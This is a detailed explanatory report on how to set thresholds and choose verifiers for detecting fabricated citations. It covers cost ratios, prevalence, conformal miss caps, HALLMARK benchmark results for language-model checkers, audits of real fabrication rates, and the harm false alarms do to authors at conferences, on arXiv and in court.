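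A raw score also needs enough distinct values. Kim and colleagues found that the language models' confidences cluster at a few values. For seven of the eight models they examined, the best possible threshold improved F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by less than 0.35 percentage points over the default of 0.5. F1 doesn't use a cost ratio, so this doesn't show that 0.5 is the lowest-cost threshold for a given R. But if a model gives nearly all its passes the same confidence, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.02 may flag nothing new or almost everything.

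### What if fabrications were more common in the test set?

Developers often test verifiers on sets in which about half the citations are fabricated, because they need many examples of both kinds. In Kim and colleagues' main test set, 54% were fabricated. A score calibrated on such a set is far too high for ordinary use, where perhaps 2% of citations are fabricated.

The correction is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of fabrication divided by the probability that the citation is grounded. A score of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. In the half-fabricated set, the odds before looking at the citation were 1 to 1. At 2% prevalence they are 2 to 98. So the corrected odds are

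9 × 2/98 ≈ 0.184,

and the corrected probability is 0.184 / 1.184, or about 0.155. A citation that was 90% likely to be fabricated in the test set has a chance of less than one in six in use.

Elkan proves an equivalent formula for any two prevalences. If b is the prevalence in the test set and b′ the prevalence in use, then

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

Instead of correcting every score, a developer can convert the threshold once:

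| R | Threshold on the true probability | Same threshold on a score calibrated at 50%, for use at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.845 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a developer who calibrates on a half-fabricated set and keeps the default threshold of 0.5 has unintentionally chosen the right threshold for R = 49 at 2% prevalence. A developer who decides that R is 9 and lowers the threshold to 0.1 makes things much worse. A raw score of 0.1 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.2%, so the verifier now flags citations as if R were about 440 instead of 9.

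The correction needs an estimate of prevalence, and published figures are rough. Kim and colleagues point out that many investigations count affected papers instead of affected references. The same raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.32 at 5% prevalence, 0.083 at 1%, and 0.034 at the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. With R = 9, the verifier should flag that citation at 5% prevalence and pass it at the two lower rates.

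Elkan's proof also assumes that only the proportion of fabrications differs between the test set and actual use. The fabrications themselves must resemble those in the test set, and so must the grounded citations. Correcting the odds can't account for a kind of fabrication that the test set didn't contain.

### What if nobody can state the costs?

An editor who doesn't know R may still be willing to say that the verifier should miss no more than 5% of fabrications. Conformal prediction, a family of techniques for attaching guaranteed error rates to any model's scores, includes a method that turns this limit into a threshold. The method needs only a set of known fabrications that were not used to build the verifier, without calibrated probabilities or an estimate of prevalence.

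1. Collect n known fabrications and score them, with higher scores meaning more suspicious.
2. Choose α, the largest acceptable miss rate.
3. Compute k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th lowest as the threshold.
5. Flag every citation that scores at or above it.

With n = 100 and α = 5%, α × (n + 1) is 5.05, so k = 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

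If a new fabrication is the same sort of thing as the 100 known ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The verifier misses it only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it among the five lowest. The chance of that is 5/101, or 4.95%. Ties can only lower this chance, because the verifier also flags scores equal to the threshold.

Rounding down is necessary because rounding up would give k = 6 and a miss rate of up to 6/101, or 5.9%. With fewer than 19 fabrications, k is zero for a 5% cap, and the only way to guarantee the cap is to flag everything. Avoiding this with a 1% cap requires at least 99 fabrications.

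The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets an editor might have collected. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains this for the equivalent guarantee on false alarms. An editor has only one calibration set, which may give a higher miss rate. With n = 100 and k = 5, there is a 44% chance that the verifier's long-run miss rate is above 5%, and about a 2% chance that it is above 10%.

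An editor who wants more certainty can use the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes as one way to limit missed alarms. The algorithm also uses one of the ranked scores as the threshold, but chooses the rank so that the error rate stays below the cap with high probability. With 100 known fabrications, an editor who wants to be 95% sure of missing no more than 5% of fabrications would use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. The lower threshold will usually cause more false alarms.

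### How many false alarms does a cap allow?

A cap on misses places no limit on false alarms. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, shows how bad this can get. He applied the method to answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, where a hallucination is a statement the documents don't support. His score combined three measures of how far an answer strayed from its documents in meaning. He calibrated it on known hallucinations, aiming to catch 95%:

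| Data | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers by several models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detection rate was close to the target every time. On HaluEval, however, the detector reached it by flagging every faithful answer too. With the cap relaxed to 20%, it still flagged 90% of them. Hallucinated and faithful answers had nearly the same scores, so any threshold low enough to catch most hallucinated answers also flagged most faithful ones.

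Fewer false alarms were possible on this task. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the same kind of answers, flagged only 7% of the faithful ones, though it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that his own score would have flagged about 78% of faithful answers at that detection rate. These tests check whether a source supports an answer, not whether a cited paper exists, but the cap is calculated the same way for both tasks.

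A cap therefore still implies a value for R. Once the threshold is set, someone can estimate the true probability of fabrication at that score and calculate the R that would justify the threshold. If the probability is 0.4%, the cap is right only if a miss costs 249 times as much as a false alarm. An editor who couldn't have named a value for R may still recognize that 249 is far too high and loosen the cap.

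Several recent methods cap false alarms instead of misses. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) does this by calibrating on prompts that did not produce hallucinations. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) suggests trying thresholds on held-out examples and keeping the one that catches the most hallucinations while the false-positive rate stays under a limit. Either approach would suit a journal that knows how many false alarms it can handle better than it knows the harm of a miss.

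Others limit the share of errors among the outputs that get through. *IntroConformal* (2026) does this for statements by models that describe images. In its reported setting, at least 83% of the statements it keeps should be factual on average. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits the probability of a hallucination among accepted answers. It shows that accepting the answers a model is confident about does not guarantee such a limit in general. Its procedure samples answers one at a time and can indicate that no acceptable rate is achievable for a given question. The citation-replacing program could use such a test to give up on claims for which the model cannot supply a real source.

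When fabrications are rare, a cap on the fabricated share of passed citations is much weaker than a cap on the share of fabrications missed. If 2% of citations are fabricated, a verifier that passes everything misses every fabrication but still meets a 5% cap of the first kind, because only 2% of the citations it passes are fabricated.

### What happens when new models fabricate differently?

The proof of the cap on misses assumes that a new fabrication could just as well have been one of the known ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption fails if the known fabrications came from one model and the new ones come from another that makes subtler mistakes.

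A threshold that misses 1% of one model's fabrications can miss 16% of its successor's. Kim and colleagues ran their own tool on references that two other researchers, Walters and Wilder, had collected from ChatGPT and checked by hand. The tool caught 99.0% of the bad references from GPT-3.5 but only 84.1% of those from GPT-4, which more often gave a real paper the wrong authors.

Artificial examples cause a similar problem. GPT-5.1 caught 84.6% of the bad references that Kim and colleagues made by altering real ones, but only 65.6% of those that a language model wrote. The gap may be even larger in Sinha's data. His threshold for the swapped answers was 0.474, while the ChatGPT hallucinations in HaluEval had an average score of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.14. If those scores are roughly bell-shaped, that threshold would have missed about five in six of the ChatGPT hallucinations.

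A small difference between the new cases and the calibration cases weakens the cap only slightly. *ConformalGuard* (2026) caps false alarms in an email-security setting, but its bound on this weakening applies equally to misses. The cap rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. Suppose 10% of new fabrications are of a kind absent from the calibration set, and the rest are unchanged. Then ε is at most 0.10, and a 5% cap rises to at most 15%.

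Sometimes only the mix of references changes. A verifier calibrated mostly on machine-learning references might start to receive more from law or history, where fabrications could be harder to detect. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for hallucinations in short answers to questions, in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. With a standard conformal threshold, the detection rate rose above and fell below its target as the mix of questions changed. Giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the incoming questions kept the rate much closer to the target. Reweighting needs at least some examples of each kind, so it can't help a verifier detect a new kind of fabrication.

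The verifier can change too. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with the same prompt and the same references in May and September 2026. Its detection rate rose from 75% to 91% and its false-positive rate from 7% to 15%, although the model's name stayed the same. A threshold calibrated in May would have come with no guarantee in September. Anyone who relies on a hosted model therefore has to recalibrate regularly, even if the fabrications haven't changed.

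Statistical tests can sometimes reveal that the assumption has failed. They track where new scores rank among the calibration scores and raise a warning if the ranks stop being evenly spread. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that a drastic change can leave the ranks looking perfectly even. Running the test on fabrications also requires knowing which new citations are fabricated, and nobody has identified the ones the verifier missed. A test that uses only the caught fabrications will make the assumption seem more reliable than it is.

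It is safer to build a new calibration set whenever a major model appears, by asking the model for references and checking them by hand. Walters and Wilder did this with 84 short literature reviews and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. At those rates, finding 100 fabrications means checking about 180 references from GPT-3.5 or 560 from GPT-4. For a model that fabricates 2% of its references, it means checking about 5,000.

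## What changes when fabricated citations are rare?

The threshold formulas apply to one citation at a time. An editor choosing a verifier has thousands of citations to check, nearly all of them grounded, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are fabrications.

### How does precision depend on prevalence?

Write b for prevalence. Out of 1,000 references, a verifier rightly flags 1,000 × b × detection rate and wrongly flags 1,000 × (1 − b) × false-positive rate. Its precision is therefore:

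precision = (b × detection rate) / (b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate).

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. Take the invented verifier from the first section, which catches 90% of fabrications and flags 5% of grounded citations:

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per fabrication caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 28 |

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of fabrication before the check multiplied by the ratio of the verifier's detection rate to its false-positive rate. At 2% prevalence, the odds before the check are 1 to 49. This verifier's ratio is 18, so the odds that its flag is right are 18 to 49. Prevalence affects only the odds before the check, so the verifier with the highest ratio has the highest precision at every prevalence.

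### What does HALLMARK measure?

Kim and colleagues built HALLMARK to compare verifiers on the same references. It contains 1,036 valid and 1,490 bad entries, 2,526 in total, in BibTeX, a common bibliography format. Nearly all the valid ones are papers from five machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the bad ones by altering real references and wrote some by hand to evade particular checks. Language models wrote others, and 108 came from real incidents.

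The bad entries cover 14 types of error, 11 of them known from real cases. A person can settle some with one check, such as a DOI that doesn't resolve or an author called John Doe. Others, such as a real title with someone else's authors, require comparing several fields. Titles that are one or two words off ("Attention Is All You Want") are among the hardest.

The main comparison uses 1,119 of the entries. It covers a simple DOI check and twelve language models, which had to judge each reference in a single call without looking anything up. The researchers also tested versions that could make up to five lookups per reference, either in public databases or through bibtex-updater, their own rule-based checker. The last column applies the precision formula to each pair of rates:

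| Verifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 5.5% |
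| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.0% | 55.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 62.3% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

On its own, bibtex-updater caught 82.0% of fabricated citations and wrongly flagged 5.1% of genuine ones, for a precision of 24.8%. Kim and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because they developed it alongside the list of error types, which may inflate its results. A two-stage pipeline built on it beats every row above, but they treat that result with the same caution.

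Newer models have superseded all of these, and nobody seems to have published HALLMARK results for them yet. They are probably better, but they would have to be much better for most of their flags to be correct. If 2% of citations are fabricated, a verifier that catches 90% of the fabrications needs a false-positive rate below 1.8% for more than half of its flags to be correct.

The benchmark may also make verifiers look better than they would in practice. Kim and colleagues kept a valid reference only if they could confirm its title in at least two databases, so the obscure works that cause many false alarms are mostly absent. Most of the models flag far more valid references when the papers are recent.

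Gemini 2.5 Pro leads in precision partly because the table leaves out the roughly 3% of entries on which it gave no verdict. If an editor treats those entries as flags, the model's detection rate becomes 49.7%, its false-positive rate 7.4%, and its precision about 12%.

### Does the false-positive rate decide whether a verifier is usable?

Kim and colleagues argue that it mostly does. A person has to check every flag, and at 2% prevalence, five out of six flags are wrong even with the most precise model in the ranking. With GPT-5.1, 24 out of 25 are wrong. A conference with limited reviewer time would soon stop using it, however many fabrications it caught.

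A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision, though. The DOI check has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, but its precision is below that of Opus 4.7, which flags more than three times as many good references. The DOI check catches so few fabrications that even its few false alarms far outnumber them.

Precision doesn't settle the choice either. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more precise than Opus 4.7 but misses over half of the bad references, while Opus misses fewer than one in ten. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They recommend putting detection first when a miss does far more harm than an extra flag, or when people downstream will filter out the false alarms. Filtering still takes those people time, so both cases depend on R.

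### When is a verifier better than none?

Without a verifier, every fabrication is a miss. A verifier prevents some of those misses and adds false alarms. If each false alarm costs 1 and each miss costs R, the verifier is worth using when

R × (fabrications caught) > (false alarms),

or, in other words, when R is greater than the number of false alarms per fabrication caught.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, catches 9.5 of the 20 fabrications in 1,000 references and raises 49 false alarms, or about 5.1 per catch. Using it is therefore better than having no verifier if R is above 5.1. Equivalently, its precision must exceed 1 / (1 + R), which is the threshold formula from the last section applied to the average flag instead of a single citation.

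If correct flags also take time to check, the break-even is slightly higher. R then has to exceed the total number of flags per correct flag, which is 1 / precision, or about 6.1 for Gemini. If the checker recognises only 80% of the flagged fabrications, the break-even rises to 7.7.

Beating no verifier doesn't make a verifier the best choice. This table gives the total cost per 1,000 references at 2% prevalence, counting only errors:

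| Verifier | Misses | False alarms | R = 3 | R = 9 | R = 20 | R = 50 | R = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | **60** | 180 | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 49 | 80 | **143** | 259 | 573 | 2,669 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.9 | 151 | 157 | 168 | **189** | 245 | 621 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 158 | 163 | 173 | 191 | **242** | 578 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 0.2 | 422 | 423 | 424 | 426 | 432 | **472** |
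| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.8 | 688 | 693 | 704 | 724 | 777 | 1,133 |

A verifier that flags more becomes the better choice once R exceeds its extra false alarms divided by its extra catches. Opus raises 102 more false alarms than Gemini and catches 8.6 more fabrications, so it is better once R passes about 12. Sonnet overtakes Opus at about 34, and Sonnet with bibtex-updater overtakes plain Sonnet at about 179.

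By these figures, the lawyer would do best with Sonnet if R is 46, and with no verifier if R is 4.6 or 0.46. This is only a rough guide, because HALLMARK contains no court decisions and the prevalence of fabricated citations in legal briefs may be quite different.

The exact crossing points could shift because the results come from different dates. Kim and colleagues collected the plain Opus and Sonnet results in September 2026 and those for Gemini, DeepSeek and the tool-using Sonnet in May. Both Claude models flagged less in May. If we use only the May results, Opus has the lowest expected loss from R = 4.7 to about 74, and the tool-using Sonnet has the lowest above that. Neither Gemini nor plain Sonnet has the lowest expected loss at any R.

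The gap between Opus and Sonnet is also tiny, at one extra catch per 5,000 references, and Sonnet beats Opus on both rates on HALLMARK's second public test set. The more robust result is that using no verifier is best when R is low, and that the tool-using version's heavy flagging is worthwhile only when R is somewhere above 70.

### How does rarity offset the cost of a miss?

If an editor considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm, that seems like a strong reason to accept many more false alarms to catch a few more fabrications.

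When 2% of citations are fabricated and a missed fabrication counts as much as 49 false alarms, raising the detection rate by one percentage point brings no net benefit if the false-positive rate also rises by one point. Among 1,000 references, the higher detection rate catches 0.2 more fabrications, which is worth 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 false alarms. The higher false-positive rate adds 1% of 980 false alarms, which is also 9.8. The two changes cancel out because there are 49 times as many grounded citations as fabricated ones, which offsets the greater weight given to each miss.

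In general, a point of detection and a point of false positives weigh the same when

R = (1 − b) / b.

If 2% of citations are fabricated and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (R = 9), a one-point rise in the false-positive rate does more than five times as much harm as a one-point drop in the detection rate. The editor should then prefer a verifier that catches 60% of fabricated citations and flags 5% of genuine ones to a verifier that catches 90% and flags 15%.

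This is consistent with the low thresholds in the last section. At R = 49 the threshold is 2%, the same as the prevalence, so the verifier should flag any citation that looks more suspicious than the average one. Such a verifier errs toward flagging in the sense that it flags citations that are very likely grounded. But when choosing between verifiers, the editor should give the two error rates equal weight.

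### Does heavier flagging catch more fabrications?

Kim and colleagues suggest a tool-using model or DeepSeek-V3.2 when detection matters most. The DeepSeek suggestion looks like a mistake, because Sonnet 4.6 catches slightly more of the bad references and flags far fewer of the valid ones. DeepSeek is therefore the worse choice at every R and every prevalence.

DeepSeek still compares poorly after accounting for the different collection dates. In May, plain Sonnet caught only 78.1%, a lower detection rate than DeepSeek's. But the tool-using Sonnet, also from May, caught 99.0% and flagged 43.1%, again better than DeepSeek on both measures.

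Even adding random flags to Sonnet's would do better than using DeepSeek. If an editor runs the September version of Sonnet and then flags a random 64% of the references it passed, the false-positive rate rises to about 70%, as high as DeepSeek's, but the detection rate rises to 97%.

Small models are an extreme case. Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run locally, catches 99.0% of the bad references but also flags 97.9% of the valid ones. When 2% of references are bad, about 2% of its flags are correct, the same as if an editor picked references at random.

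### Is 2% a realistic prevalence?

That figure is probably far too high for most published papers, even at the conferences Kim and colleagues had in mind. GPTZero found fabrications in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, only 1.1% of those accepted, and the share of affected references is even lower.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026), which uses GPTZero's data to test another checker, reports 100 fabricated references in those papers. Assuming each of the 4,841 accepted papers has about 50 references, that is 100 in 242,000, or 0.04%. The true rate is higher if GPTZero missed some.

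Fabricated references may be more common at other conferences. Among the language-technology papers that Sakai and colleagues checked, the share with a fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). But even if each affected paper had two fabrications among 50 references, only about 0.1% of references in 2025 would have been fabricated.

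The largest count of individual fabrications comes from an audit published in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or 0.004%. The rate has risen steeply, and HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers in early 2026. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is still only 0.015% of references.

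Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate, 0.27%, in the same archive of biomedical papers. The two methods probably err in opposite directions. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. They would therefore have missed every fabrication without one. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues would be too high if part of the rise in unmatched titles had a cause other than fabrication.

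*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), a smaller audit with hand checks, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 scholarly references in 50 recent survey papers about language models. This rate, 0.14%, falls between the rates above.

The first version of İlter's study reported that 17% of citations in the same papers could not be traced. Almost all of that figure came from errors in the checking program. When a PDF lost the space after a DOI, for example, the program read the next words as part of the DOI and marked it as invented. İlter later checked the 939 citations that the program had classified as phantoms and found no fabrications among them.

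Fabricated citations are more common when a language model's output reaches the verifier with little editing. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that 35 of the 176 citations in GPT-4o's literature reviews on mental health were fabricated. The rate was 6% for depression, a heavily studied topic, and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

| References checked | Share fabricated |
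|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 (Topaz's team) | 0.004% |
| Accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers (GPTZero's count, at 50 references each) | 0.04% |
| Surveys about language models (İlter) | 0.14% |
| bioRxiv, PubMed Central and arXiv, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.21% to 0.39% |
| SSRN, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.91% |
| Manuscripts rejected by arXiv, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.2% |
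| Literature reviews by GPT-4o | 19.9% |

So 2% suits social-science preprints or manuscripts that already look dubious, but it is at least five times too high for the other papers in the table.

### What happens to the break-even at other rates?

Each break-even value of R is proportional to (1 − b) / b, so it rises quickly as fabrications become rarer. Using the rates in HALLMARK's main table:

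| Cheapest choice | 20% prevalence | 2% | 0.39% | 0.14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, if R is below | 0.4 | 5 | 27 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to | 1.0 | 12 | 62 | 168 |
| Opus 4.7, up to | 2.8 | 34 | 179 | 485 |
| Sonnet 4.6, up to | 15 | 179 | 932 | 2,530 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | above 15 | above 179 | above 932 | above 2,530 |

When 20% of citations are fabricated, a verifier is worth using even if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, Gemini would be barely worth using for the journal with an R of 30, where each missed fabrication wastes the time of ten readers. At 0.14%, that journal would do better with no verifier than with any of these.

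If Opus 4.7 had the same false-positive rate on the roughly 242,000 references in the accepted NeurIPS papers as on HALLMARK, it would raise about 37,000 false alarms. Clearing them at five minutes each would take 3,100 hours. It would catch about 91 of the 100 known fabrications, which is 34 hours of checking for each one caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro would need about 1,000 hours to catch 48, or 21 hours each.

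A much lower false-positive rate helps, but when fabrications are rare, most flags can still be wrong. In İlter's second audit, the automated first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, and 5 of them were. Its precision was only 10%, even though its false-positive rate was about 0.5%, far below any in HALLMARK's table. It also missed 8 of the 13 fabrications, which İlter found by checking another 277 references whose titles partly matched a real work. That took about 34 fruitless checks for each extra fabrication, so the wider search was worthwhile only if missing a fabrication is at least 34 times as bad as making a fruitless check.

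Fabrications also tend to cluster in the same papers. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. At NeurIPS, the 53 affected papers contained 47 fabrications beyond the first in each. If each paper has 50 references, that is about 1.8% of their remaining references, more than 40 times the rate for the conference as a whole. To save effort, an editor could therefore screen every paper with a verifier that rarely raises false alarms, and flag more aggressively only in papers with a confirmed fabrication. The 2% column of the table roughly applies to those papers.

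### How many papers get a false alarm?

A per-reference false-positive rate can seem harmless because most papers have dozens of references. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* reports that GPTZero plans to check all 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, objected that a tool with 99% accuracy would falsely flag 200 of them.

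The verifier checks every reference separately, but that estimate treats each paper as a single decision. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 1% of good references, and its errors are independent. A paper with 50 good references then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of at least one false alarm. If all 20,000 papers were like this, about 7,900 would be wrongly flagged. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 5%, the chance would be 92%.

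If errors were independent, limiting false alarms to 200 papers would require a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per reference. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in papers that cite obscure or badly indexed work, so fewer papers would be affected at that rate.

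## When is a false alarm the more harmful error?

An author who runs a verifier on a draft can clear a false alarm in minutes. If a conference rejects the paper because of the same false alarm, the author can lose months of work.

### What follows a flag

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. According to its retrospective on the review process, a system looked up each paper's references in several databases and on the web. The organisers write that the system had a "significant false positive rate" but give no figure. Area chairs, who each oversee reviews for a group of papers, looked at the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, then checked all of them again by hand. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

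ICLR was gentler with reviewers who seemed to have let a language model write their reviews. The organisers acted only when two detectors both classified a review as entirely machine-written, and they simply notified the area chair, who could consider this when judging the review's quality. The evidence was weak, but the consequence was mild enough that a false alarm did little harm.

ACL, a major language-technology conference, acted later in the process, during final checks of papers it had already accepted for 2026. An automated system flagged suspect citations, and senior organisers confirmed which references did not exist. ACL then rejected more than 100 of the accepted papers, while acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. According to an update issued after a meeting with the ACL executive, the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.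 Nothing suggests that these flags were wrong, but if the system had flagged a real reference and the organisers had missed the mistake, the paper's authors would have lost just as much.

arXiv's penalty falls on the authors themselves. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Hallucinated references were his first example. As 404 Media reports, banned authors would afterwards need a reputable peer-reviewed venue to accept each new paper before they could post it on arXiv.

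Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced this on X and not on a formal arXiv page. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some will need peer-reviewed work first, typically for three submissions. Sigurðsson said that arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. One person's bad reference could therefore get a whole team suspended, although arXiv makes an exception for collaborations of thousands.

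A section chair has to confirm each case and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Some scholars still consider a year too harsh for a first offence. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity campaigner, who welcomes the ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell papers to researchers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce it. Thousands of manuscripts a year would qualify, and staff would have to judge each one and answer the appeals. With so many cases, staff may also be tempted to trust the flag without checking it.

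A public accusation can harm researchers even when no rule penalizes them. GPTZero's list of fabrications at NeurIPS names each paper, and Shmatko and colleagues also count the fabrications by university, counting each one against every institution with an author on the paper. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that an expert on its machine-learning team had reviewed every flagged citation. That review is a real safeguard, but the reviewer is not neutral, because GPTZero sells the tool that flagged the citations.

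### Which real works get flagged?

ICLR's example of a false alarm is a paper whose original title is not in English. An author cites it under a translated title, the databases hold only the original, and the lookup fails. Archival and unpublished works also cause false alarms because they may not be online at all.

Even well-indexed papers can look suspicious. Tay took 100 references from two AI search tools for academic papers, Consensus and Undermind, and ran them through a verifier called Scholar Sidekick. It flagged seven, and all seven were real. Tay traces the flags to four kinds of defect:

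- The study existed in several versions with different titles, and the verifier had found another version.
- The reference had no DOI, so the verifier had to search by title alone.
- A detail such as the first author was wrong, often because of how the name was formatted.
- The title had lost or changed a word. "Cite Unseen", for example, had become "Unseen".

This was a small, informal test, but it shows what happens to careful users, for whom every flag is a false alarm because none of their citations are fabricated.

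Springer Nature's director of research integrity told Retraction Watch that references often lack DOIs and that simple checking tools can produce false positives.

The authors most exposed to false alarms are therefore probably those who cite old, regional or non-English work, such as historians and legal scholars.

Correct flags are also unevenly distributed. Zhao and colleagues found nonexistent references especially often in papers by small and early-career teams. These teams will be penalized most often, and a one-year ban probably harms a doctoral student who needs publications more than it harms a professor. People may also be less likely to believe an innocent member of such a team.

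### Does a nonexistent source prove that the author used AI?

Authors cited nonexistent papers before chatbots existed. Elsevier, a large academic publisher, once included an invented reference in its formatting instructions to illustrate the desired style, and the reference ended up in nearly 400 articles and conference papers. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) attributes this to sloppy writing, poor quality control and possibly a software bug. A verifier should flag every one of these references, but it would be a mistake to infer that the authors had used a language model.

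An author can also copy false details from a source that ought to be reliable. Roth (2026), in *A hallucinated NeurIPS citation propagated into OpenReview and Google Scholar*, describes a reference to a paper at NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet announced its decisions. Roth first called the reference "clearly hallucinated", then found the same entry in the citation exports of Google Scholar and OpenReview, the site that hosts the conference's submissions. An author who had carefully copied the official entry would have seemed to have fabricated the reference.

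Several entries on GPTZero's NeurIPS list are ambiguous in this way. One reference has the title of DeepFM, a paper on recommendation systems, but takes its authors, venue and year from a different, famous paper. A language model could have mixed them up, and so could a person who pasted one entry over half of another. Another entry leaves out two of a real paper's authors, adds someone else and names the wrong conference, but its title is correct, so a reader could still find the paper in seconds.

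AutoSciDACT, a paper on automated scientific discovery, replied that "a mistake was made in the generation" of its listed reference. The printed reference was about annotating videos, and its arXiv number led to an unrelated article. GPTZero was right that this reference did not exist, but AutoSciDACT had meant to cite a real paper, which has the same first author and is about self-supervised learning. The explanation appears as an update below the list, so it reached readers only after the accusation had.

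On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer's brief had cited two nonexistent cases. She admitted that she had not checked them sufficiently, but denied that generative AI had written that section and could not explain where the cases came from. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding how the errors occurred. A tracker of AI failures still listed the case as a documented AI incident. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the court did not find that AI was involved, but adds that the lawyer's denial does not prove she avoided AI.

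The evidence needed therefore depends on the offence. ACL's rule covers nonexistent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so proof that the source does not exist is enough. arXiv punishes authors for not checking what a model wrote, so its moderators also need evidence that a model wrote the reference. Suppose a moderator is 99% sure that a reference does not exist and, if it does not, 90% sure that a language model produced it. The chance that the author committed arXiv's offence is then at most 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

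Some references are stronger evidence of carelessness than a failed lookup. One lists its author as "Firstname Lastname". GPTZero notes that the article may be real, but even if it is, nobody can have checked the reference properly.

### Has anyone been punished for a real reference?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a researcher losing a paper or an arXiv account over a reference that turned out to be real. This is only mildly reassuring, because ICLR does not report how many authors appealed or won, and a rejected author has little reason to publicise the rejection.

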